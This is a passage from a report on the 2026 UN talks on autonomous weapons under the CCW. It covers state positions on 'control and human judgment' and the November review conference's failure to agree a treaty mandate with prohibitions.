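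At the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, delegates argued about how much control this meant. The chair had changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". In the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old wording could suggest continuous control over the weapon. Israel thought people could exercise judgment through the weapon's design, the limits on its operation, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Canada likewise said that people could take the necessary steps before or during an attack. On either view, a commander who sets a casualty limit before launch could meet the requirement.

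In the ICRC's view, IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Its delegate did not insist on direct control over the weapon either, but wanted binding limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the mission, and the number of strikes, so that people could control the effects. The draft set no maximum for duration or area. Canada did not regard the listed measures as existing obligations, or think that states had to apply all of them together. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, and that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

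One proposed amendment would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". The munition over the village well would fail that test as soon as the enemy jammed its radio. Singapore objected that the wording contradicted the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has only seconds to react. Singapore's second point holds for air-defence systems switched on only when an attack is imminent, because the military situation hardly changes between activation and impact. It does not help to justify leaving a munition out of contact above a village for an hour.

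The group adopted its report by consensus on the last day. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the result at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the agreed elements include requirements for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and for people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

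Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through major changes at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also says that the report falls short of the progress made in the talks, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Before the session, the ICRC (2026) had asked for any future treaty to include its proposals to ban targeting people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature.

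### The November 2026 conference

The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Support for a treaty looked broad. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states had voted for a UN resolution in October, and that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years. But Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law already applied in full, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

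The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on 21 November, the final night. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone. The conference decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

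The conference therefore did not settle who may set a casualty limit for an autonomous weapon, how long the limit stays valid, or whether civilians may be near the target. For now, a commander who sends out a weapon with such a limit has to answer those questions under the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions. On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which renews the call to ban autonomous weapons that target people. If supporters pursue that ban through the CCW, they will need Russia and the United States to agree.
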